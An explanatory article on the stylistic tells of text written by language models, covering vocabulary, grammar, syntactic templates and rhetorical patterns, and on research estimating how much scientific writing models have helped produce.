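# How to tell text written by language models: words, sentence patterns, layout and detection

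## What counts as a tell and how it is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluent text on request, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 their output has spread through journal articles, student essays and web pages. It differs from human writing in vocabulary, grammar and layout, and it tends to be more even. People call a feature that betrays such text a tell. Here is an invented example of what a chatbot might return when a user asks for a few lines on community gardens:

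> **The Quiet Power of Community Gardens**
>
> Community gardens aren't just about growing vegetables — they're about growing connections. Across the city, these vibrant spaces stand as a testament to shared effort, fostering trust, resilience, and a sense of belonging.
>
> - **Health:** Fresh produce supports better everyday nutrition.
> - **Community:** Shared work brings different generations together.
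> - **Environment:** Green plots help cool crowded neighborhoods.
>
> Ultimately, community gardens remind us that when people grow together, whole neighborhoods thrive.

Some of the tells here are single words, such as "vibrant", "testament" and "fostering", which are ordinary English but which models have used far more often than people do. Others are sentence patterns. The opening denies one thing to assert another, and the second sentence ends with a clause that begins with "fostering" and lists three things. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o used this kind of clause, the present participial clause, 5.3 times as often as human writers. Tells of layout and proportion are visible only in the piece as a whole, which has bullet points with bold labels, three items of exactly six words each, and a last line that repeats the first.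 The long dash is a less reliable sign. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* lists it among the common features of AI text, but an analysis in The Economist, quoted by Gruber (2026), found that by August 2026 only Claude still used more dashes than human writers.

### From next-token prediction to chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The committee has not yet reached a", it might give "decision" 60%, "verdict" 10% and "banana" almost 0%. The program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it has a page of text. In training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of existing text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually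 came next gets a higher probability. A stylistic habit is therefore a slight bias in these probabilities. A model that makes "delve" slightly too probable wherever the word would fit will overuse it across thousands of pages, though most of those pages won't contain it.

A model with only this training is a base model. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and then usually on judgements of which answers are better, which makes the favoured kind of answer more probable (preference training). The result is an instruction-tuned model, and practically every chatbot is one. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave both kinds of model the first 500 words of a text.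 The base models continued it, but the instruction-tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, and would summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it until the researchers added an instruction to continue.

### Rates and ratios

A tell is a feature that occurs at a clearly different rate in model-written text than in comparable human text. The rate may be a count per million words, or the share of documents that contain the feature at least once. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives a ratio. A feature with a ratio well below 1 is as good a tell as one with a high ratio. For example, Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent ("the window was broken") about half as often as people did.

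A word can be much more common in model text than in human text and still be missing from most model texts. Suppose a word occurs 2 times per million words in human text and 50 times per million in model text, a ratio of 25. A 500-word model text would contain it only 0.025 times on average, so at least 39 out of 40 such texts would lack it. Real words show the same pattern, though less extremely. In the comparison by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, about as high as such ratios get, but 77% of its outputs didn't contain the word.

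*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of abstracts that contain each word with the expected share. It reports both the ratio and the difference between the two, because ratios favour rare words. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times the expected share of abstracts, though few abstracts contain it. "Potential" had a modest ratio but appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

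Raw counts can also mislead when one document supplies most of them. The small base version of Meta's Llama 3 used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) guards against this by recording only whether a word appears in a 50-token window, placed at the same relative position in the human and the model text. A word repeated within the window counts once, and a word has no more chances to be counted in a long text than in a short one.

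### Three research designs

The before-and-after design compares the same kind of document from before and after ChatGPT's release. Kobak and colleagues used 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, they drew a straight line through its share of abstracts in 2021 and 2022, extended the line to 2024, and counted anything above it as excess. The share of abstracts containing at least one of ten common style words, such as "crucial" and "notably", was 13.4 percentage points higher than expected. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points. They therefore estimated that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had gone through a model. The figure is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. The method doesn't require researchers to generate text or guess how scientists prompt their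 chatbots.

The obvious problem with this method is that word frequencies also change with subject matter. In 2017, "Zika" appeared at 40 times its expected share, with no chatbot involved. Kobak and colleagues sorted the excess words by hand into content words and style words. They found that almost all the excess words during the pandemic were content words, whereas almost all those in 2024 were style words. Formatting changes can also distort the results. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, found an apparent 33-fold excess for a phrase meaning "conclusion and suggestions" in a year before ChatGPT existed, because some journals had adopted labelled sections. Lee removed the labels, kept only journals with abstracts from both periods being compared, and ran the procedure on 2022 as a placebo. In that test, no style word exceeded its trend by as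 much as one percentage point.

Placebo tests can't check whether people's word use would have followed the extrapolated trend after 2022 without language models. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), report that words typical of ChatGPT are entering spontaneous speech, so some of the surplus may come from people who have picked up the vocabulary. Other writers now avoid the notorious words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), think both effects are smaller than that of direct editing by models, but they acknowledge that it is unclear which of the two is stronger and that the extrapolation becomes less reliable further from 2022. The linguist Tom Juzek says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing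 and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show".

A parallel corpus contains texts known to be written by humans or models and matched by topic or opening passage, so the remaining differences should reflect the writer. Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave the first chunk to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the second human chunk. Other corpora match texts more loosely. Graphite's *Five Percent*, an analysis of web articles, summarizes each reference article in 100 words so that models can write on the same topic.

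The prompt is the weak point of this method because the researcher chooses it and the model's style changes with it. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a short instruction to continue or the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT itself used in 2023. With the long instructions, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with the short one. Such differences can change estimates a lot. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that used prompted text for comparison and, on the same data, estimated the share of model-influenced computer-science abstracts in early 2024 at 35% and 18%. The model's task also matters. Lee had models draft Korean abstracts from titles and polish existing ones, and concluded that light polishing could not have produced the vocabulary of the 2026 journals, however many authors used it. Occasionally a "tell" comes from the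 prompt itself. Llama's instruction-tuned versions overused the word "continuation" because they sometimes began by introducing their output as one.

The human texts used for comparison need as much care as the model's. Milička and colleagues compared the two halves of the same human texts and found the second halves less conversational and more informational, so a model's shift means little unless we know how much human writing shifts on its own. Genre matters even more. Many of the words GPT-4o overuses are unremarkable in a novel, and Reinhart and colleagues found them conspicuous because they also appeared in its news and academic prose. Even within scientific writing, the best tell depends on which texts are compared. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) examines published papers from before and after ChatGPT, as well as a set of model paraphrases. The use of very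 common words such as "the" and "of" best separates the groups in the published papers, while the age at which people typically learn the words does so in the paraphrases.

The remaining design gives a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart the same opening passage and compares their continuations. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news, keeping only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector (a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be model-written), flagged 98.5% of the instruction-tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. Topic and length do not easily explain this gap. It suggests that much of the recognisable style comes from the later training,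 and that machine text does not all look alike to a detector.

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is only possible where the developer has released both, which OpenAI has not done for GPT-4o. The two versions also need different prompts, since only the tuned one follows instructions. Base models sometimes fall into loops, so Anand and colleagues filtered out degenerate continuations and had another model help pick sound ones. Their figures therefore cover only selected base-model texts. Recent base models may also have trained on web pages that chatbots wrote. Milička and colleagues liken OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, because it is free of that contamination. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned ones, so any difference may come from the tuning or from the newer generation.

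### A body of text and a single document

These designs support conclusions about collections of texts. Kobak and colleagues say that their method cannot identify individual abstracts. The same limit applies to *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which estimated the prevalence of model-modified text across 1,121,912 papers from shifts in word frequency. Pew found that the rate of the "it's not just X, it's Y" pattern on English-language web pages rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 2.36 at the start of 2026. That is a marked change over a very large sample, but a person reading those pages would still meet the pattern only about once every 4,200 words.

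The chance that a single document containing a tell is model-written also depends on how common model-written text was to begin with. Take the word with the ratio of 25 again, and suppose that one in ten 500-word texts came from a model. A text that contains the word then has roughly a 74% chance of being model-written. If only one in a hundred came from a model, the chance is about 20%. The absence of the word is almost no evidence, lowering the chance in the first case only from 10% to 9.8%. But across 2,000 such texts, or a million words, 50 occurrences where 2 would be expected in human writing are very unlikely to be luck.

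### From word lists to detectors

In 2023 and 2024 most of the attention went to single words, which are easy to count but also easy for a writer to delete. Lee cites evidence that "delve" declined in abstracts once it had become famous as a marker, while less discussed markers kept rising. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (December 2024), Juzek and Ward studied where the overused words come from and suggested that later work look beyond the word level. Reinhart and colleagues did so with 66 mostly grammatical features. A classifier using these features correctly identified whether a text came from a human or from one of six models 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It mistook 9.8% of the human texts for machine output.

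Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, mentions bold type in odd places alongside "load-bearing" and "it's not X, but Y", and then uses the detector Pangram to measure AI writing. Pangram flagged almost none of the economics papers from 2022, but it flagged at least one 300-word stretch in almost half of recent economics preprints. Pew also ran a detector, Open Pangram, on its sample of almost half a million web pages, and used counts of dashes and stock words to illustrate what such software picks up. Holzwarth and colleagues instead counted words in the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers and found signs of model-assisted writing in 89% of those from December 2025.

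## Words that models overuse

To estimate model use from vocabulary, researchers first need to know which words to count. Some early lists came from informal impressions of ChatGPT's style, but Kobak and colleagues derived theirs from biomedical abstracts in PubMed. They took the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years, and compared word frequencies in the same way.

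### Expected and observed frequency

They first recorded which of 273,112 words appeared in each abstract published from 2010 to 2024. A word counts only once per abstract, and "mask" and "masks" are separate words. The main analysis covers the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024.

For each word, *p* is the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it and *q* is the share that earlier years predict. The researchers calculated *q* by adding twice the word's growth from 2021 to 2022 to its 2022 share. If a word rose from 2.0% to 2.3%, for example, *q* is 2.9%. They left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected that year's abstracts. If a word had been declining, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level, so a pause in the decline does not count as an excess.

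The ratio *p*/*q* and the gap *p* − *q* are large for different words. A word with an expected share of 0.1% and an observed share of 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points. A word with an expected share of 50% and an observed share of 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points. In 2024, the words with high ratios included "delves", "underscores" (13.8) and "showcasing" (10.7). The words with large gaps were much plainer and included "potential", followed by "findings" (4.1 points) and "crucial" (3.7 points).

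Two years is a short period from which to predict a trend. The linguist Mark Liberman, responding to the 2024 preprint in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, noted that scientific vocabulary drifts for decades even without chatbots. "Explore" had been growing more common relative to "investigate" for about 25 years, and "delve" relative to "explore" since 2009. The expected share allows for such steady growth, but not for accelerating growth. More reassuringly, when Kobak and colleagues applied the method to each year from 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point.

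### From a gap to a lower bound

For every 1,000 abstracts from 2024, the gap of 5.2 points for "potential" means that 52 more contain the word than the trend predicts. If models are the only reason for the surplus, they must have been used on at least 52 abstracts, because revising one abstract can add at most one to the count. The real number is probably much larger, because some of the revised abstracts would have contained "potential" anyway and others still lack it after revision. If revision added the word to one abstract in five, for example, 52 extra abstracts would mean 260 revised ones.

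A rare word gives only a very weak lower bound on the share of texts that models helped write, even if its use has risen sharply. Liberman found forms of "delve" in 0.59% of PubMed records from the first part of 2024, about 17 times the rate in 2022. He noted that even if ChatGPT had helped write all of those records, they would fall far short of the preprint's "at least 10%".

The larger figure comes from combining words. Kobak and colleagues measured the gap between the share of abstracts that contain at least one word from a set and the expected share. Adding up the gaps for individual words would count many abstracts several times. A larger set doesn't always give a better bound, because once it includes enough common words, nearly every human abstract contains one of them, which leaves little room for an excess. The researchers therefore included only style words up to a certain frequency.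 A cut-off of 2% gave the largest gap and left 291 words.

They chose the ten common words by hand. These include "across", "additionally", "particularly" and "within", which hardly anyone would notice in an abstract. The two sets share no words, so their almost equal gaps separately support the minimum of 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

The bound varied widely by country, journal and field. It was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together and 25% for the open-access journal *Sensors*. The highest values were for combinations of these groups, such as 34% for South Korean papers in *Sensors* and 41% for computational papers from China.

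These differences may not all reflect how much each group uses models. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting the odd words in a model's output, which would hide their use of models from this method. They argue that the true share across the field may be closer to the highest bounds, above 30%. That is a guess, since the groups with the highest bounds may just use models more. But Holzwarth and colleagues later got a similar figure, 31% for 2024, when they applied a less conservative method to the abstracts of open-access biomedical papers.

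### Style words and pandemic nouns

The pandemic is a useful comparison because it also changed the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts abruptly. Kobak and colleagues found 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024. Merging grammatical variants such as "delve" and "delving" reduces these counts to 180 and 343.

Excess content words and excess style words also differ in part of speech. The researchers labelled all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 without seeing which year each came from. Nouns made up 79% of the content words, which included "respiratory" and "remdesivir" from the pandemic. Verbs made up 66% of the 379 excess style words in 2024, and adjectives made up 14%. A new disease brings new nouns into the papers about it, but it's hard to think of a research topic that would make authors across biomedicine write "exhibited" and "enhancing" more often.

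The 2024 change was also larger than the one during the pandemic. Four words that would identify almost any paper on COVID-19 ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021, about half the gap for model-associated style words in 2024. None of this rules out a change in fashion that coincided with ChatGPT by chance, and Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that word counts can't separate the causes of a stylistic change.

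### Juzek and Ward's 21 focal words

Checking whether ChatGPT overuses the words that have become more common can help identify the cause of the increase. Juzek and Ward used this check to build the word list for *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They compared how often each word occurred per million words of PubMed abstracts in 2020 and in the first months of 2024, and found about 7,300 statistically significant increases.

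For many of these words, such as "omicron" and "metaverse", the increase had an obvious explanation. Juzek and Ward independently reviewed the list, starting with the largest percentage increases. They removed irrelevant items, such as year numbers, and words whose increase could be explained by scientific advances or world events. They kept any word they disagreed about, and stopped when they had 50 words whose increase had no evident cause.

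For the last step, they drew 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each in a couple of sentences, and had it write a new abstract of about 200 words from the summary alone. It declined a few, which left 9,953. They kept a word on the list only if it was significantly more frequent in the generated abstracts than in the human originals. This removed "mash", which had become ten times as common in PubMed for no clear reason but which ChatGPT does not overuse. Of the 50 words, 21 remained, including "delve", "intricate", "underscores" and "surpasses".

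Each of the 21 words has become more common in published papers and is overused in generated ones. The list is far from complete. Ranking by percentage increase favours rare words, and the cut-off at 50 leaves out common ones like "potential" that matter most for estimating how widely models are used. A single model also wrote all the generated abstracts, from scratch rather than by editing a draft. Juzek and Ward could only partly explain why that model overuses these words.

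The increase extends beyond PubMed. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) tracked 12 terms in six large databases of scholarly papers and found that "delve" rose by about 1,500% from 2022 to 2024, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%.

### Estimates for 2025

Recent studies have moved from abstracts to full papers, where the mere presence of a marker word is much weaker evidence of model use. In 2022, 83% of the biomedical papers in the collection that Holzwarth and colleagues used already contained at least one of 251 marker words.

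Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026) covers 7.3 million articles that Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS published from 2020 to 2025. Siler identified 228 words whose frequency rose sharply after 2022 and scored each article by how often it used them. An estimated 57% of the 2025 articles showed signs of a model's influence, compared with 12% in 2023. The affected articles ranged from those with slight traces of that influence to those that a model had mostly or entirely written.

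According to Holzwarth and colleagues, the estimate depends on how much the distribution of these rates after 2022 overlaps with the earlier one. Suppose that before ChatGPT 60% of articles had a low rate of marker words, 30% a medium rate and 10% a high one, and that the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The two distributions have 70% in common (30 + 30 + 10), so the method would attribute the other 30% to models. With only two groups, articles with and without a marker word, the same calculation would give a gap like the one Kobak and colleagues used. Using rates can therefore also pick up papers that would have contained a marker word anyway but now contain many.

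Siler presents the 57% as an estimate of the share of articles that show a model's influence, whereas Kobak and colleagues claim only a minimum. But Holzwarth and colleagues argue that Siler's figure is also an underestimate, because it rests on the implicit assumption that human and model-assisted articles never have similar rates. In the invented example, the new shares would also arise if models had assisted half of all articles, with 30% of those in the medium group and 70% in the high one, but the overlap would still give an estimate of only 30%.

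Their own method starts from the same presence-or-absence counts as Kobak's but gets more out of them. Let β be the share of papers that a model has processed, and *m* the share of those papers that contain the word. Then

*p* = (1 − β)*q* + β*m*, and so β = (*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *q*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the trend predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by 0.67, the share that would have lacked the word, raises the minimum to 25%. With a large enough set of words, nearly every model-processed paper contains at least one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to β. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore exclude sets that give unstable results, choose the set with the highest minimum from the rest, and treat that minimum as an estimate of β. For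 full papers, they estimated 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025.

They tested the procedure on simulated papers, where it recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation used known human frequencies for each word, so it did not test the extrapolation, the most doubtful part. The formula also assumes, not quite correctly, that authors who use models would otherwise have used the marker words as often as everyone else. In 2022, words from the set of 251 appeared in 92% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers, but in 79% of papers from other countries, where the estimated use of models is now about twice as high. This difference could make the combined estimate somewhat too high.

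The effect of extrapolation on these estimates is clearest in astronomy. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted marker words in 207,111 papers, adjusting for length and subfield. They calibrated the rate for assisted writing on 392 papers whose authors disclosed model use. They estimate that 54% of papers in 2025 were written with model assistance, with a statistical margin of 8 points either way. Changing only their assumption about how unassisted writing would have changed since 2020 could raise the estimate by as much as 26 points. The estimate did not fall below 36% in any of their checks.

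| Study | Texts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, minimum only | – | 13.5% | – |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, open access | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical full papers, open access | 19% | 52% | 77% |
| Siler | Full papers from four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy full papers | – | – | 54% |

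Full papers give higher figures than abstracts partly because they are longer, so there are more places where authors might use a model and a marker word might appear. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took random passages of 255 words. In December 2025 they estimated that authors had used models on 68% of such passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. A paper can therefore count towards the 77% even if its authors wrote most of it without a model.

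### Model vocabulary in human speech

If authors have adopted enough of these words themselves, even Kobak's minimum could be too high.

Unscripted speech is useful for checking whether people have picked up these words themselves, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a spontaneous conversation. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier with about 90% accuracy had labelled unscripted. The researchers predicted each word's frequency from a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than predicted. Its use also rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, but fell slightly in sports podcasts.

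The effect extends beyond "delve". The researchers ranked 3,535 words by how much ChatGPT increases their use when it edits human text. Of the top 36 words, 28 became more frequent in speech than predicted, 13 of them clearly so. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their predicted levels.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When they then described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were still 58% and 23%. The experiment shows that people pick up words quickly, but it was too short to show whether they keep them for months.

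People do adopt model vocabulary, but whether that undermines the estimates depends on how much they adopt. An increase of 44% is a ratio of 1.44, whereas "delves" reached 28 times its expected share of abstracts. Scientists may borrow more freely in writing than podcasters do in speech, but borrowing on the podcast scale would explain very little of the rise in "delves".

Common words are weaker evidence of model use. In Liberman's counts, forms of "potential" went from 25.6% of PubMed records in 2022 to 28.9% in early 2024, a ratio of only 1.13, which a modest change in human habits could produce. In speech, however, the increases were largest for the words ChatGPT favours most and became smaller further down the ranking. The podcast data therefore fit the view of Holzwarth and colleagues that direct editing matters more than people adopting the words, though nobody has directly measured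 adoption in scientific writing.

### Avoided words and edited drafts

The use of "delve" in speech peaked around the middle of 2024, as people were starting to recognize it as a sign of ChatGPT, and later fell below the predicted level. In a sample of podcasts on all topics, it ended up 35% below that level, though with a wide margin of error. The drop suggests that some people now avoid a word they would once have used.

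When authors avoid marker words, estimates of model use come out too low. Deleting "delve" from a model's draft removes evidence of real use, and dropping it from unassisted writing lowers the human rate below the prediction, which hides part of the excess that models create elsewhere. Saad and Ting tried to measure the decline in marker words using papers that disclose model use, because a drop within that group can't be due to fewer authors using models. They found that the excess of marker words in assisted writing more than halved between 2023 and 2026. Estimates that don't allow for this would increasingly understate model use. The sample includes only 26 disclosures from 2023, and authors who disclose may edit differently from those who don't. Part of the decline may also come from newer models, which favour some of the old words less.

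An estimate of how many papers a model has touched, even a perfect one, would not show what the model did to them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* shows that polishing can change the vocabulary. The researchers asked colleagues and students which prompts they used to improve their writing, and chose ten, such as a request to polish the text. They used these prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 3,000 passages from language-technology papers written before ChatGPT. The polished versions had longer and more complex words. Published papers in the field changed in the same way after ChatGPT's release, with "utilize" becoming more common relative to "use" and "subsequently" relative to "then", so the researchers attributed the change to models. Lee's Korean study found that light polishing could not account for the vocabulary there, so whether polishing explains the change may depend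 on the language and on how heavily authors revise.

Researchers report using models mostly for editing. Saad and Ting read 513 statements in which astronomers disclosed using a model, and almost all gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. In one survey collected by Holzwarth and colleagues, which covered 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Those answers probably understate drafting, which is more awkward to admit. Saad and Ting found disclosures in only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025, or about one disclosure for every 66 papers that showed signs of model use.

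## Grammar and sentence patterns

Text from language models also has recurring grammatical patterns, which may remain after an author deletes "delve" from a draft. Reinhart and colleagues measured these patterns using 66 features from the linguist Douglas Biber, whose 1988 book compared speech and writing. A few concern word choice, such as hedging phrases, but most are constructions that can occur in text on any subject.

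### Biber's features

After Reinhart and colleagues removed refusals and unusable answers, they had 8,290 human texts that all six models had continued. These are some of the features that best separated the writers, with invented examples:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The river rose overnight, **flooding the car park**. | 5.3 |
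| "That" clause as subject | **That the bridge survived** surprised the engineers. | 2.6 |
| Nominalization | The **closure** of the library caused **disappointment**. | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | The hall was **cold and damp**. | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | The window **was broken**. | about 0.5 |

A participial clause adds a second event without starting a new sentence. A nominalization turns a verb or adjective into a noun, so "people felt let down when the library closed" might become "the library's closure caused disappointment," which no longer mentions the people. Both pack more information into each sentence. The four instruction-tuned models used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the human rate.

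Some patterns were specific to one model family. The two GPT-4o models rarely joined whole clauses with "and", while the Llama models did so more often than people did. GPT-4o also overused words like "barely" and "nearly", which Llama avoided.

The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions moved away from those rates. The 70-billion-parameter models wrote no more like people than the 8-billion-parameter ones. The tuned models differed from human writing even though every model was given 500 words of it and told to match its style. A later section discusses why tuning has this effect.

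The classifier separated human from machine text better than its 66% accuracy suggests. It had to choose among seven sources, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It labelled only 4.2% of model texts as human. When Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human text from one particular model's, accuracy was typically 93–98%, even on a second collection of texts. Accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, where classifiers trained on base Llama's text did no better than chance. The general style carries over between genres and models better than the exact mix of features does.

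*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different set of essays. Essays written with models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people. Even when the models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People who revised their own essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

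### Syntactic templates

A fixed list of features can only find the habits that are on it. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, used software to find repeated patterns of any kind. The software replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech and then looks for sequences of tags that recur across a body of text. Two invented sentences can share all their tags and none of their words:

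| Determiner | Adjective | Noun | Past-tense verb | Preposition | Determiner | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | shy | boy | hid | behind | the | old | barn |
| A | small | firm | grew | into | a | global | brand |

A sequence of tags counts as a syntactic template if it occurs often enough in the whole collection. Shaib and colleagues set the cutoff at the 100 most frequent sequences of four to eight tags.

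They used three measures. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Because a longer text has more chances to contain one, they also calculated templates per token, which is the average number of templates per text divided by the average text length in words. For the compression ratio, they joined all the tags into one sequence and compressed it with gzip, a program that saves space by storing repeated strings only once. A higher ratio means more repetition. If the file shrinks from 600 kilobytes to 100, the ratio is 6.

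They then compared models' summaries with human ones. On average, 95% of the models' summaries of film reviews contained a template of six tags, compared with 46% of the human summaries. For GPT-4o the three measures gave these results:

| Summaries | Writer | Texts with a six-tag template | Templates per 1,000 words | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Human | 46% | 40 | 5.31 |
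| Film reviews | GPT-4o | 98% | 41 | 6.11 |
| News | Human | 36% | 13 | 5.33 |
| News | GPT-4o | 91% | 26 | 5.71 |
| Medical evidence | Human | 83% | 49 | 5.63 |
| Medical evidence | GPT-4o | 96% | 11 | 6.12 |

The template rate alone exaggerates the difference. Per word, GPT-4o used templates about as often as people did in film summaries and much less often in medical ones, where human authors also follow a formula. Other models stood out more, such as Llama 3 70B, which used 151 templates per 1,000 words when it summarised film reviews. GPT-4o's compression ratio was higher than that of human text in all three genres, but text length can affect that measure too.

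In a test of OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, more random word choice barely changed how often templates appeared. A setting called temperature controls how often a program picks less probable tokens, and raising it usually makes the wording more varied. Shaib and colleagues found that between 96.6% and 97.4% of the model's film summaries contained a template at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95, compared with 97.0% when the program always chose the most probable token. This is probably because a random choice often replaces one adjective with another, so that "tense and stylish" becomes "gripping and elegant" and the tags stay the same. The researchers did not report results for higher temperatures. When the model wrote without a task, the share was lower, at 71–77% with random sampling.

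OLMo probably learned many of its templates from existing text. The paper's abstract reports that 76% of templates in model-generated text occur in pre-training data, compared with 35% for human-authored text. The body of the paper gives 75% and 34%, but describes the second figure as the share for randomly chosen sequences that are not templates. If that description is right, the method produces some of the gap, because templates are common sequences by definition. Saved versions of OLMo provide better evidence. The earliest, saved after 4 billion tokens of training, could already predict templates much more easily than other sequences. A model can therefore learn a pattern in pre-training even if later training determines how often the model uses it.

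### "Not X but Y"

Readers complain more about a few rhetorical patterns than about participles. The best known denies one thing to assert another, as in "it's not X, it's Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) links it to epanorthosis, a figure in which speakers return to their own words to strengthen, soften or retract them. Cicero uses it when he complains that the conspirator Catiline still lives, then corrects himself: "Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The chatbot version often has nothing to correct. Boggia's example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", which makes sense only if someone thought it was a course.

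The "not X, but Y" construction is useful when someone does believe X, so counting it can't show whether a writer misuses it. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied both how often and how well the Mandarin version, *bushi X, ershi Y*, is used. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a collection of human texts. The paper also assessed 307 of the models' uses by whether the statement was wrong or misleading, whether the context gave any reason to consider X, and whether rejecting X told the reader anything new. Only 1.3% were defective, but 52.8% were correct and unnecessary. For example, one model wrote that Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", although nobody had suggested that this was all it meant.

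By the same test, a third of the 33 human uses of the construction were also unnecessary. The models therefore differed from people more in how often they used it than in how well they used it. The comparison is rough because the human texts were answers to different questions and a Claude model supplied the labels, though the researchers then audited them.

In English, the quieter versions of the pattern have grown most. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, compared 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. They counted these constructions per 10,000 words:

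| Construction | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| X, not Y | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| not X but Y | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| not only X but Y | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| instead of | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The figures for "X, not Y" understate its growth. The researchers checked a sample of matches and found that only 38% of those from 2019 were real instances, compared with 94% of those from 2026. With this correction, the construction became about ten times as common. Writers can't simply have had more alternatives to reject, because "instead of", which means nearly the same as "rather than", became rarer.

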